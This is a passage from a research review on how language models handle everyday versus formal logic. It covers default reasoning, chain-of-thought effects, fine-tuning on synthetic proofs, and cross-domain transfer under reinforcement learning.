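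The bias most likely comes from the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. The two Olmo models share a base model, as do the two Qwen3 models, and in both pairs the reasoning version is far more formalist. If training on mathematics and science is responsible, the bias is an unwelcome side effect of skill transfer. But the comparison can't establish that, because the versions differ in all their later training, not just in how much mathematics it contained.

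All seven models are open-weight, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Nothing in the results suggests that a larger model would be less formalist. gpt-oss-120b has a stronger bias than gpt-oss-20b, but that is only one pair of models. Frontier models may have had more training on ordinary conversation, which could reduce the bias. We can't tell without running the test on them, which would be easy because it has only 200 problems.

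### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Default reasoning departs from classical logic in a different way, because it isn't monotonic. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we should withdraw the conclusion. "Birds fly" is a generic, a generalisation that allows exceptions, whereas a single flightless penguin refutes "all birds fly".

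Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored their 28 models on the fifteen patterns that experts find uncontroversial, first with immediate answers and then with a chain of thought. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5 | 80.9 |
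| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1 | 36.6 |

The best models did very well without a chain of thought. For the weaker ones, the right benchmark is about 80% rather than 50%, because twelve of the fifteen patterns call for "yes" and a model that always said "yes" would get that score. Phi-2 and the two larger Llama 2 models scored between 78% and 80%, which may reflect little more than a tendency to answer "yes".

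Reasoning step by step often lowered accuracy on default reasoning. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% with immediate answers, a chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 points, and only four models improved. Yi Chat 34B and the two larger Llama 2 models lost 33 to 42 points each, and without them the average loss would be under 6 points. The ten weaker models gained about 9 points on average, so the average change across all 28 was a drop of about 4. In mathematics, we would expect a chain of thought to help the strongest models.

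Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers to find out what caused the errors. Sometimes a model treated a generic as a universal claim and rejected it because of an exception. Sometimes it insisted on deductive certainty when the question asked only for a reasonable inference. Models also rejected generics because they weren't true of enough cases, or reasoned sensibly and then contradicted themselves in the conclusion. The first two errors resemble the formalist bias, because writing out the steps seems to have led the models to apply a stricter standard than the question called for.

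The same models often failed to apply the strict standard when a question called for it. A model should say no when asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows *deductively* from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", because a generic allows for cats that aren't cute. The average model was right only 25% of the time on questions of this form. It was right 75% of the time when the premise was "all cats are cute" and the answer was yes. These results suggest that most of the models either took generics as universal claims or were inclined to say "yes". The Keio models, which are newer, switched to strict logic far more reliably, although they were tested on different problems.

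Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested no reasoning models. *ABD* (2026) includes recent ones, but it tests default reasoning in formal logic. The model is given several small worlds in which some objects break a default rule, and it must write a formula that says which objects are exceptions. A program checks that the formula works, and formulas that mark fewer exceptions score better. Of eleven frontier models, several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, usually wrote valid formulas. GPT-5.4 was best at minimizing exceptions, but its formulas were very long and often failed on new worlds. *INDUCTION* found that GPT-5.4's longer formulas also failed on new worlds when the rules had no exceptions, so this finding does seem to carry over from classical to default reasoning. Both tests are entirely in symbols, though, so they don't show how the models handle "birds fly" in ordinary prose.

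### Combining two questions

A failure found in mathematics can also be looked for in questions of common sense. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, start from a simple idea. If two questions have nothing to do with each other, a model that gets both in one prompt should reason for about as long as it would on the two separately. Let C(x) be the average length of a model's reasoning on question x, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a pair of unrelated questions, C(both) should be close to C(first) + C(second). They call this property compositionality and measure violations as

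average of |C(both) − C(first) − C(second)| / average of (C(first) + C(second)),

so that 0 is perfect and 0.5 means that the length is off by half on average.

Eleven reasoning models scored between 0.32 and 0.53 on 250 pairs of problems from different branches of mathematics, usually because they reasoned for less time on a pair than on its two problems separately. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,180 tokens on a problem about cookies and 3,550 on one about polynomials, and got both right every time. When given both at once, it used 730 tokens and succeeded in a quarter of its attempts.

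Zhang, Sun and colleagues then built pairs in the same way from 500 questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and gave them to three of the models. Each scored 0.48, compared with 0.53, 0.32 and 0.34 in mathematics. The failure recurred, and two of the models did worse than before. The ranking didn't carry over, since the model that was clearly worst in mathematics was level with the others on common sense.

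These figures measure the length of the reasoning, and they don't show whether the answers got worse on the commonsense test. They may also overstate the problem. A model uses some tokens to restate the question and introduce its answer, and it can use fewer of them by handling two questions together. Those tokens are probably a larger share of the total on an easy commonsense question. The lengths also vary from one attempt to the next, so even a model that followed the rule on average would score above 0. All three models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

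*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026), a second test built on CommonsenseQA, measures accuracy on questions whose four options each join two possible answers with "and", "or" or "neither … nor". If Sammy wants to go where the people are, "local events and social venues" is a good answer, and so is "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks". Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 82.5 out of 100 on "and", 70.1 on "or" and 39.6 on "neither … nor". Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.1 on "neither … nor", which is worse than guessing. It may have been choosing options that sounded plausible and ignoring the "neither".

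Part of the drop comes from bad labels in the test. Human annotators agreed with only 73.6% of the official labels for "neither … nor", against 89.2% for "and". But bad labels can't explain a score below chance, and people got 7 out of 10 right on a small sample. Llama scored 72.2% on the original CommonsenseQA, which also suggests that it has trouble combining common sense with logic. A model's common-sense score can therefore overestimate how well it will do when a question adds even a simple logical word.

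### Choosing a logic to suit the domain

If everyday reasoning doesn't fit classical logic, another logic may fit it better. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares four logics. A language model writes formulas for some premises, a conclusion and an explanation connecting them, and an automated prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

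One of the four logics was first-order. Another was KD, a simple modal logic of obligation in which "you must" automatically implies "you may", a step that needs an extra premise in a first-order system. The other two handle conditional obligations, such as what someone ought to do after breaking a rule. The test had 103 problems, 47 of them in bioethics. In one, a patient who is badly confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. Respecting autonomy counts against treating the patient and promoting wellbeing counts in favour, but a confused refusal isn't an autonomous choice, so the first reason no longer applies.

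GPT-4o with KD reached a proof most often, on 77.67% of the problems, but the best logic depended on the domain. First-order logic did best on commonsense problems, while the modal and conditional logics did better on default reasoning, reasoning about "must" and "may", and bioethics. This complicates the question of whether findings carry over, because a result obtained with first-order logic as the standard of correctness may partly reflect a poor match between that logic and the domain.

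The differences between domains rest on few problems, because the 56 outside bioethics cover four kinds of reasoning, or about 14 each. A proof can also succeed because the model added a questionable premise. For the feverish patient, GPT-4o repaired the KD proof by adding the premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment has fallen away. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the prover can't check whether the premise is true. KD worked best here, but it is also the standard deontic logic, in which the inference in Ross's paradox is valid, so people would disagree with it elsewhere.

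### Where a chain of thought helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that thinking step by step, in a chain of thought, helps models much more on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks than on others. Results in mathematics had led researchers to believe that it helps on almost any reasoning task. The team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with immediate answers, in 1,218 experiments. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

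They call a problem symbolic if it fits a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system, so that a solver could compute the answer once someone had translated the question. "12 × 4" is symbolic. An example of a non-symbolic problem is the question of where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall). Someone could write rules about rivers and cups, but there is no standard way to do it. Puzzles such as murder mysteries fall in between, because a simple rule links motive, means and opportunity to guilt, but deciding whether a suspect had a motive takes common sense. Default reasoning is hard to classify under this definition because it has many formal systems and no agreement on which is right.

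Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The gains reached 66.9 points on grade-school mathematics, but scores on commonsense and reading questions changed little or not at all. On MMLU, a test of dozens of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

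Another experiment suggests why. The models turned a problem into a formal plan, such as a short computer program, and then either answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software that ran it. The plan alone didn't produce most of the gain. Working through it helped a lot, and having software run it usually helped more. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by carrying out calculations, though rather unreliably, and this is of little use for an everyday question about cups and rivers.

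The division is less clean than the averages suggest. Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, a chain of thought gave a significant improvement in 59 of 182 comparisons, and only 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder successor. One of the larger gains in the literature was on a test of legal argument. Sprague and colleagues reply that this test also "requires substantial reasoning ability", but if every exception involves hidden reasoning, their claim becomes difficult to refute. It may be more accurate to say that a chain of thought helps when the model must keep track of many steps to reach an answer, as it can with law questions but doesn't with many commonsense questions.

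All these results come from models prompted to write out their steps. There is less evidence about reasoning models. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still presents Sprague and colleagues' conclusion as the current view. It adds that a chain of thought can make models worse at learning rules with exceptions, which fits the drop in default reasoning.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third. More training in reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better judgments about people, but the results differ across tests, so we can't conclude that it generally makes those judgments worse.

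Reasoning doesn't always help on formal tasks either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual characters of a text, which have exact answers. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with its reasoning mode on or off on four tasks that it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt included one worked example. When a model can already do a task without reasoning, more steps mostly give it more chances to make mistakes. But reasoning greatly helped DeepSeek V4 Flash on the modal logic test, which it could hardly do without it.

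## Training on worked logic proofs

Programs can write logic proofs in any quantity, so researchers can fine-tune a model to imitate them and then test it on mathematics, code or ordinary prose. The results conflict. One group found gains in almost every subject it tested, while another found no meaningful gain, and one of its models became much worse at arithmetic.

### Building a corpus of proofs

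Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, created a collection of problems called Formal Logic Deduction (FLD). Their program builds each problem in five steps:

1. It grows a proof tree. Starting from one randomly chosen inference rule, it attaches further rules wherever the conclusion of one matches a premise of another.
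2. It fills the tree with formulas, which join up to three simple statements with "and", "or" and "not".
3. It adds up to about 20 distractors, irrelevant facts that resemble the useful ones. If the proof needs "if A and B, then C", a distractor might be "if A and C, then B".
4. It turns the formulas into English with templates such as "if A, then B" and "A leads to B", and fills them with random content about, say, earthquakes or hamburgers.
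5. It presents the premises at the tips of the tree as facts and the final conclusion as a hypothesis. For a false hypothesis it negates the conclusion, and for one that the facts leave open it deletes some of the facts.

The model must write out the steps and answer "proved", "disproved" or "unknown".

An older collection, RuleTaker, uses only two inference rules, both for "if-then" statements. FLD uses about a dozen basic rules of first-order logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that chains of these rules can reproduce any valid inference in that logic, so a model that mastered them should handle rules it has never seen.

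Within formal logic, FLD's wider set of rules helped a little. Morishita and colleagues trained T5, a small language model, on one collection and then gave it 300 examples from another. Averaged over six collections, three from each family, T5 wrote correct proofs for 81.3% of problems when first trained on FLD, 78.5% when first trained on RuleTaker, and 62.6% without this first round of training.

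FLD's advantage over RuleTaker disappeared on EntailmentBank, a set of arguments written by people, whose steps are often looser than those of strict logic. On the easiest version, T5 scored 36.8% without logic training, 39.2% after FLD and 39.4% after RuleTaker. Morishita and colleagues suggest that one ordinary step can correspond to a long chain of basic rules, and T5 was poor at long chains. Even after training on proofs of up to eight steps, it got 59% right at depth 2, 24% at depth 3 and 8% at depth 4.

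### Gains in logic, mathematics and code

A year after FLD, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) presented its successor in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*. They based it on four design principles. First, the content should be arbitrary, because a model that has seen modus ponens only in sentences about the Earth might learn a rule about the Earth. They therefore drew on about 100,000 words. Second, the problems should include tempting but insufficient premises, such as A alone beside the rule "if A and B, then C". Third, the proofs should vary in length and use many rules, so they added useful derived rules to the basic set, for a total of about 50. Fourth, the wording should vary.

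They call the training Additional Logic Training. They trained two Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these problems in a single pass, then tested them on 31 benchmarks, mostly with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average scores.

| Tests | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
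| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other, mostly science and common sense | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 points in logic and up to 10 in mathematics and code, but those are the best results on single benchmarks. The average gains are smaller, and smaller still on tests that depend more on knowledge.

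In language inference, a model judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. After the training, the 70B model correctly judged that "a woman is moving" follows from "an Indian woman is dancing with her partner". This requires knowing that dancers move, which the model can't have learned from the logic problems. Morishita and colleagues infer that the model combined its old knowledge with a new skill in logic. That may be true of this answer, but the model's score on SNLI, the benchmark the example comes from, went from 82.6 to 82.3, so new mistakes must have offset the corrections.

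It is also unclear how much of the gain in code comes from learning logic. Training the 70B model on PARARULE-Plus, a collection with RuleTaker's two rules, raised its logic score by only 0.3 points but its code score by 3.0, about half the code gain from the new collection. The researchers also made five versions of their collection for the 8B model, each violating one of the principles. The logic score fell by as much as 2.3 points, though it didn't change when they cut the vocabulary to 100 words or used a single wording for each formula. The code score was slightly higher with all five versions than with the original collection.

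Some of the improvement may come from learning how to set out an answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks, the 70B model's score with chain of thought rose from 50.1 to 60.8 when the prompt contained no examples, but only from 82.1 to 83.6 when it contained three. Training a comparison model on orderly text without logic would have helped separate this effect from any improvement in reasoning.

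### A null result

Marchiafava, Sen and Moua (2025), in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, got a very different result. They generated formulas from four letters and used an automated prover called E to search for proofs that one formula entails another. E proves an entailment by deriving a contradiction from the first formula and the negation of the second.

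In one of their examples, the premise is "b, and either not b or not c", and the conclusion is "either not a or b, and either b or c". If the conclusion were false, one of its halves would be false, and either way b would be false. That contradicts the premise, which includes b.

They kept 10,000 successful proofs, converted them into English and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2 on them. These are the percentages of correct answers.

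| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.06 | 78.09 | 43.29 | 22.37 |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 67.53 | 66.99 | 41.11 | 38.52 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 37.88 | 36.88 | 9.88 | 11.25 |
| ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The larger model hardly changed. It solved 26 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, which could be chance. The smaller model's GSM8K score halved, and missing answers don't explain the drop, since the share of problems without a usable answer stayed between 4% and 5%. But on MMLU-Redux that share rose from 7.7% to 13.3%, which could account for the whole drop in its score there.

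Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that learning these proofs doesn't carry over to reasoning in general. But they don't report whether the fine-tuned models got better at propositional proofs, so the models may have had no new skill to transfer.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Additional Logic Training | Proofs by contradiction |
|---|---|---|
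| Training problems | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Logic | first-order | propositional, four letters |
| Rules | about 50 | those of the prover E |
| Distractors | up to 20 | none added |
| Hypotheses that don't follow | included | left out |
| Proof style | steps from facts to hypothesis | refutation of the opposite |
| Models | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Qwen2 Instruct, 1.5B and 7B |
| Protection against forgetting | a penalty for moving far from the original weights | no such penalty |

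Forgetting is the most likely cause of the small model's collapse. When Morishita and colleagues trained the 8B Llama on PARARULE-Plus without the penalty, its mathematics score fell from 39.6 to 29.1, but with the penalty it fell only to 39.2. The 70B model lost less than a point without the penalty, so small models seem more vulnerable, and Qwen2 fits that pattern. Marchiafava and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and usually limits forgetting. But they trained on the proofs three times with a batch size of one, which could mean about 30,000 updates, compared with 390 for Llama.

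However, forgetting doesn't explain why the 7B model failed to improve, and neither does model size, since an 8B Llama did. A narrow range of rules can't be the whole reason, because RuleTaker has only two and still produced about half of the 8B model's average improvement. Removing the distractors from the 2024 collection reduced the improvement by only a third. Perhaps a collection can still be useful if it lacks one of these features, but not if it lacks most of them. The models' starting points may matter too. Qwen2 Instruct had already been trained to answer questions and began at 80% on GSM8K, so there was probably less ability left to elicit.

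Marchiafava and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many of their tests need first-order logic. This explanation fits poorly with the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which are also propositional, raised a mathematics score by 24 points.

Nobody has compared refutations with direct proofs while holding everything else fixed, but proof style makes a difference. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems from FLD and a similar collection, with solutions written in four styles. The first row of the table shows the model before training.

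| Solutions in the training data | FLD | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| English | 67.5 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Symbols, defined first | 63.2 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Symbols, relevant facts only | 66.7 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Symbols, not defined | 52.8 | 53.9 | 48.3 |

Training on English proofs gave the best results on all three tests, although models trained on symbols wrote cleaner proofs, with one rule per step. On FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural language, English proofs raised the score by 2.4 points, or about five questions out of 203. Training on undefined symbols made the model worse. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports a larger gain on FOLIO, 10.2 points, after fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on problems that mix logic with numbers.

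### Varied problems and persistent shortcuts

Xia and colleagues disguise logic problems with a method they call template transformation, which serves the same purpose as FLD's random content. For example, one proof shows that "if p then r" follows from "if p then q" and "if q then r". If p is replaced throughout with "if a then b", q with "a", and r with "if b then a", the formulas look quite different, but every step of the proof still works. Xia and colleagues applied such a replacement 70% of the time during training, so that memorising particular strings would help the model less. They propose four tests of whether a model has learned to reason, all within Boolean logic: disguised problems, deeper proofs, more letters, and finding several proofs of the same conclusion.

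Fine-tuned models can learn shortcuts even on very simple logic problems. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, used problems that take at most three steps. For example, if Alice is not judgmental or she is sincere, she is judgmental or timid, and she is not timid, then she is judgmental and therefore sincere. They trained models on 100,000 of these problems to predict immediately whether a conclusion follows. They tested the models on new problems from the same generator and on problems from the rule-priority and label-priority generators that had exposed BERT's shortcuts. The table gives accuracy at depth 3.

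| Model | Same generator | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.4 | 93.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| o3-mini, not fine-tuned | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

The logic is no harder in the last two columns, but the label-priority problems repeat some premises, and both sets put plain facts, such as "Alice is timid", at the end of the list. Ariyani and colleagues found that these details affect even Llama 3.1 8B, which looks robust in the table. Moving the plain facts to the beginning lowered its accuracy by up to 14 points. Training on varied orders narrowed the gaps, but the model then did worse on the label-priority problems at depth 3.

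People repeat themselves and mention facts in any order, so a model with this weakness would probably have trouble with the same logic in conversation. The weakness may be specific to models that answer immediately, since the reasoning model o3-mini did well on all three sets without this training.

### Symbolic training and realistic questions

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested transfer to less formal questions more directly. The training used three kinds of symbolic puzzles. In deduction, the model finds true and false values that satisfy a formula. In induction, it continues a number sequence. In abduction, it works back from a conclusion to the facts that would make it true. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B learned to imitate worked solutions written by two larger models. The tests included detective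 puzzles, explanations of everyday events, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia that the models had to check against evidence.

The largest gain was 14.6 points, and training on deduction tended to help most. Even on detective puzzles, which call for abduction, the models scored highest after training on deduction (26.2% for Llama and 44.5% for Qwen) and lowest after training on abduction (21.5% and 38.6%).

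Of the 64 combinations of student, teacher, puzzle type and training method, 50 improved scores on the everyday explanations and 41 on FOLIO, but only 18 did on WinoWhy, where the model must tell a good reason from a similar bad one. The 14.6-point gain was the largest in about 320 comparisons.

The teachers' own scores make it doubtful that the students were learning better deduction. Llama 3.3 70B solved 33% of the deduction puzzles and Qwen3-30B solved 82%, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove incorrect solutions from the training data. Yet the Llama student averaged 58.7% on the realistic tests after imitating Llama's deductions and 54.8% after imitating Qwen's. The researchers suggest that students learn better from a teacher of the same family. But Qwen3-8B also reached its best realistic average, 70.1%, after training on Llama's deductions, even though imitating Llama lowered its symbolic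 puzzle scores in 43 of 48 cases.

The training may instead have brought out a habit of sticking to the premises. One FOLIO problem includes a false statement about where Antarctica is. The original Qwen3-8B rejected it and relied on real geography, while a version trained on deduction accepted it for the sake of argument and got the official answer.

### Formal text before ordinary text

All these models had already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) instead started by training new models on formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings that follow exact rules. A model with a billion parameters then learned to predict English as well as it would have without this step, from a third less training data.

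In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) wrote out 247 inference patterns, generated logic proofs from them, and trained a model with 254 million parameters to predict each next step. After 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, they discarded the parts of the model that store its vocabulary and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Because they discarded those parts, the meaning of individual symbols can't have carried over. For comparison, they trained other models that began with nested brackets, operations such as sorting, or no formal text.

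The proofs made little difference to how well the model predicted English. Perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 11.07 after training on proofs or brackets and 11.18 with no formal text. The difference was much larger on 17 simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word or finding an answer in a passage. The model that began with proofs averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for brackets, 77.3% for no formal text and 76.8% for sorting and similar operations. It also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach 80% than the model with no formal text.

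The method probably helps somewhat less than these figures suggest. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model given formal text first reached 80%, which would exclude any task where only the ordinary model did well. They also trained just one model of each kind on the full amount of text. The tasks test basic language skills, so they don't show whether the model reasons better in English.

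The benefit of formal text may have little to do with deduction. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on simple operations such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. After about two million tokens of this material, a small model needed only 55% of the usual English text to predict English equally well. In a separate experiment, training on nested brackets raised a tiny model's accuracy from about 10% to 98% on retrieving an item from a long list. Shuffling the symbols in the training material removed such gains, so its structure must matter. Keeping track of which symbols belong together is useful for both reading and proofs, and a model could learn to do it from ordinary text or from proofs.

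Models can also train on formal text alongside ordinary text instead of before it. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed web text with solver-checked problems in first-order logic, planning, grammar and equations. The best results came when about a third of the tokens were symbolic. With that mix, models assigned higher probability to the correct answers on tests of mathematics, logic and table reading, and predicted ordinary text slightly better. All the models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Lacombe and colleagues think the benefit could plausibly extend to legal reasoning and to weighing scientific hypotheses, but they haven't tested either.

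## Reinforcement learning on logic, puzzles and mathematics

Models trained to imitate logic proofs sometimes improve at mathematics and sometimes get worse. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for its own correct solutions. Researchers who train models this way on logic mostly find that mathematics scores rise, but part of the improvement may have little to do with logic.

Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO or a close variant. The model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates

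advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

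### A grid of training and test domains

To measure transfer, researchers can train a separate copy of a model in each domain and test every copy in every domain. The results form a grid, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Cells on the diagonal show the gain from training in the test domain, and the other cells show the gain from training in a different domain.

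Yang and colleagues filled in such a grid for Qwen3-4B-Base. Their logic problems are all knights-and-knaves puzzles, and their "puzzles" come from a collection with 36 other kinds of task. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
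| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Any of the four kinds of training raised the mathematics score by a similar amount. On the logic test, only logic training made a large difference. We can put such comparisons on one scale with a ratio:

transfer ratio = gain from training in another domain / gain from training in the test's own domain

The ratio is 24.2 / 25.7 = 0.94 from logic to mathematics and 9.0 / 76.6 = 0.12 from mathematics to logic. There are several reasons not to conclude from these ratios that logic training provides almost everything that mathematics training does, while mathematics training provides very little of what logic training does.

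The ratio depends heavily on its denominator. Mathematics training added 9.0 points in both science and logic, but the ratio is 0.33 for science and 0.12 for logic. Logic has the larger denominator partly because its training and test problems came from the same collection of knights-and-knaves puzzles. The mathematics test, MATH500, came from a different source than the mathematics training problems, so it was a harder test of what the model had learned.

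Although all four copies began as the same model, their MATH500 scores at the first training step also differed, ranging from 36.4% to 41.8%. The copy trained on logic happened to start lowest. It finished at 60.6%, behind the copies trained on mathematics (66.3%) and science (62.6%). The ratio of the logic copy's gain to the mathematics copy's gain falls from 0.94 to 0.79 if we measure both from the average starting score.

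Some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has difficult four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%, so it may only have learned to pick an option more often.

Finally, the ratio can't show whether two kinds of training improve the same thing. When Yang and colleagues trained models on logic and then mathematics, the models scored 82.9% on MATH500, compared with 82.8% for models trained on mathematics alone. (These scores come from a separate set of results in the same paper and are higher than the ones above, another sign that scores depend heavily on how a test is run.) If logic training had added a skill that mathematics training doesn't provide, the combination should have done better. Both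 kinds of training seem to have produced much the same improvement.

### Other grids

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and one further trained to follow instructions, on mathematics, code and puzzles, including knights and knaves. Mathematics training raised the base model's knights-and-knaves score from 17.9% to 26.7%, while training on the puzzles raised it to 94.3%. The transfer ratio is 0.12, the same as in Yang and colleagues' grid, although the two studies used different models and mathematics problems.

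The ratio from puzzles to mathematics is less stable. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%, and training on mathematics raised it to 76.0%, so the gain from puzzles was 0.61 times the gain from mathematics. The instruct model started at 69.0% and reached 73.2% with puzzles and 72.6% with mathematics, a ratio of 1.17. This is weak evidence that puzzles are the better training for mathematics, because the two final scores differ by only three problems out of 500.

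Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry between subjects in a larger comparison of training and test domains, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains, and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training in other domains raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, reading tables and predicting what a program does rose mainly after training in the same domain. Like Yang and colleagues, they think this is because pretraining includes much more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles.

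The Guru results also show that transfer is greatest on easy tests. After training in other domains, scores rose readily on MATH500 but much less on the harder AIME competition. An experiment that tests mathematics only with MATH500, as Yang and colleagues' does, may therefore overstate how much logic training helps.

Two of the grids seem to give conflicting results for Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Mathematics training appeared to transfer strongly in Li and colleagues' experiment, raising the base model's score from 0.3% to 21.5%. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested two models that other teams had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics, and these scored 1.0% and 0.6% on a similar test. Their own model, trained on all six domains, scored 39.4%.

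Li and colleagues also found that training on code raised the Zebra score even more, to 31.2%, and that the instruct model scored 31.5% before any reinforcement learning. Mathematics training then lowered the instruct model's score slightly. A likely explanation is that the base model could solve some of these puzzles before training but didn't present its answers in a form the grading program could read.

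The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, can greatly affect a model's score. Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on knights and knaves with one template. The trained model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that template but 1.8% with the one that Qwen models normally use, although its knowledge of mathematics was the same in both tests.

The grids also differ on code. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training in other domains helped with it, while Li and colleagues found that mathematics training usually hurt. The base model's average code score fell from 67.5% to 29.6% after it was trained only on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The difficulty of the training problems may matter. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues switched from mixed to mostly hard mathematics problems, the score on MATH500 rose from 75.8% to 78.6%, but the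 score on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 problem generators and a partly filled grid of transfer between domains for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on logic raised scores by 13.3 points on pattern tasks, which the paper calls "cognition", 9.1 on graphs and 2.9 on algorithms, and lowered them by 0.8 on games. The grid has no results for transfer from logic to algebra, arithmetic or geometry, and logic isn't among the test domains. It also has no results for training and testing on the same domain, so we can't calculate transfer ratios. The largest reported transfer was from algorithms to algebra, where the score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%.

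### From puzzles to mathematics

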